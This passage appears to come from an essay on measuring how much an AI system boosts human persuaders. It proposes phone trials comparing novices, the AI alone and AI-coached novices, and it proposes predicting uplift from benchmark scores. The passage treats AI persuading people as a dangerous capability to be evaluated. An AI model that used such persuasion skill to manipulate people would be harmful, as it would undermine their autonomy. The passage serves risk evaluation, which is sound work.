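A developer could start by testing three groups of persuaders by phone: novices alone, the AI alone and novices who read out the AI's words. With 1,800 targets each, this would take about 5,400 conversations, around half the number of participants in the Google DeepMind studies. If the AI alone did best, its result would probably be a good upper estimate for coached novices, who could exceed it only by using their own judgement to improve on the AI's advice. If either human group did better, the developer would have reason to pay for the coached groups as well.

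The developer would not have to repeat the whole experiment for every release. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict a new model's uplift from cheaper benchmark scores, and running new human trials when the prediction is worrying or as a spot check. For persuasion, the success rate of the AI alone would be an obvious score to include. The developer would need to update the prediction as AI voices improve, because if people stopped hanging up on them, the AI could become much more successful on its own without becoming a better coach.
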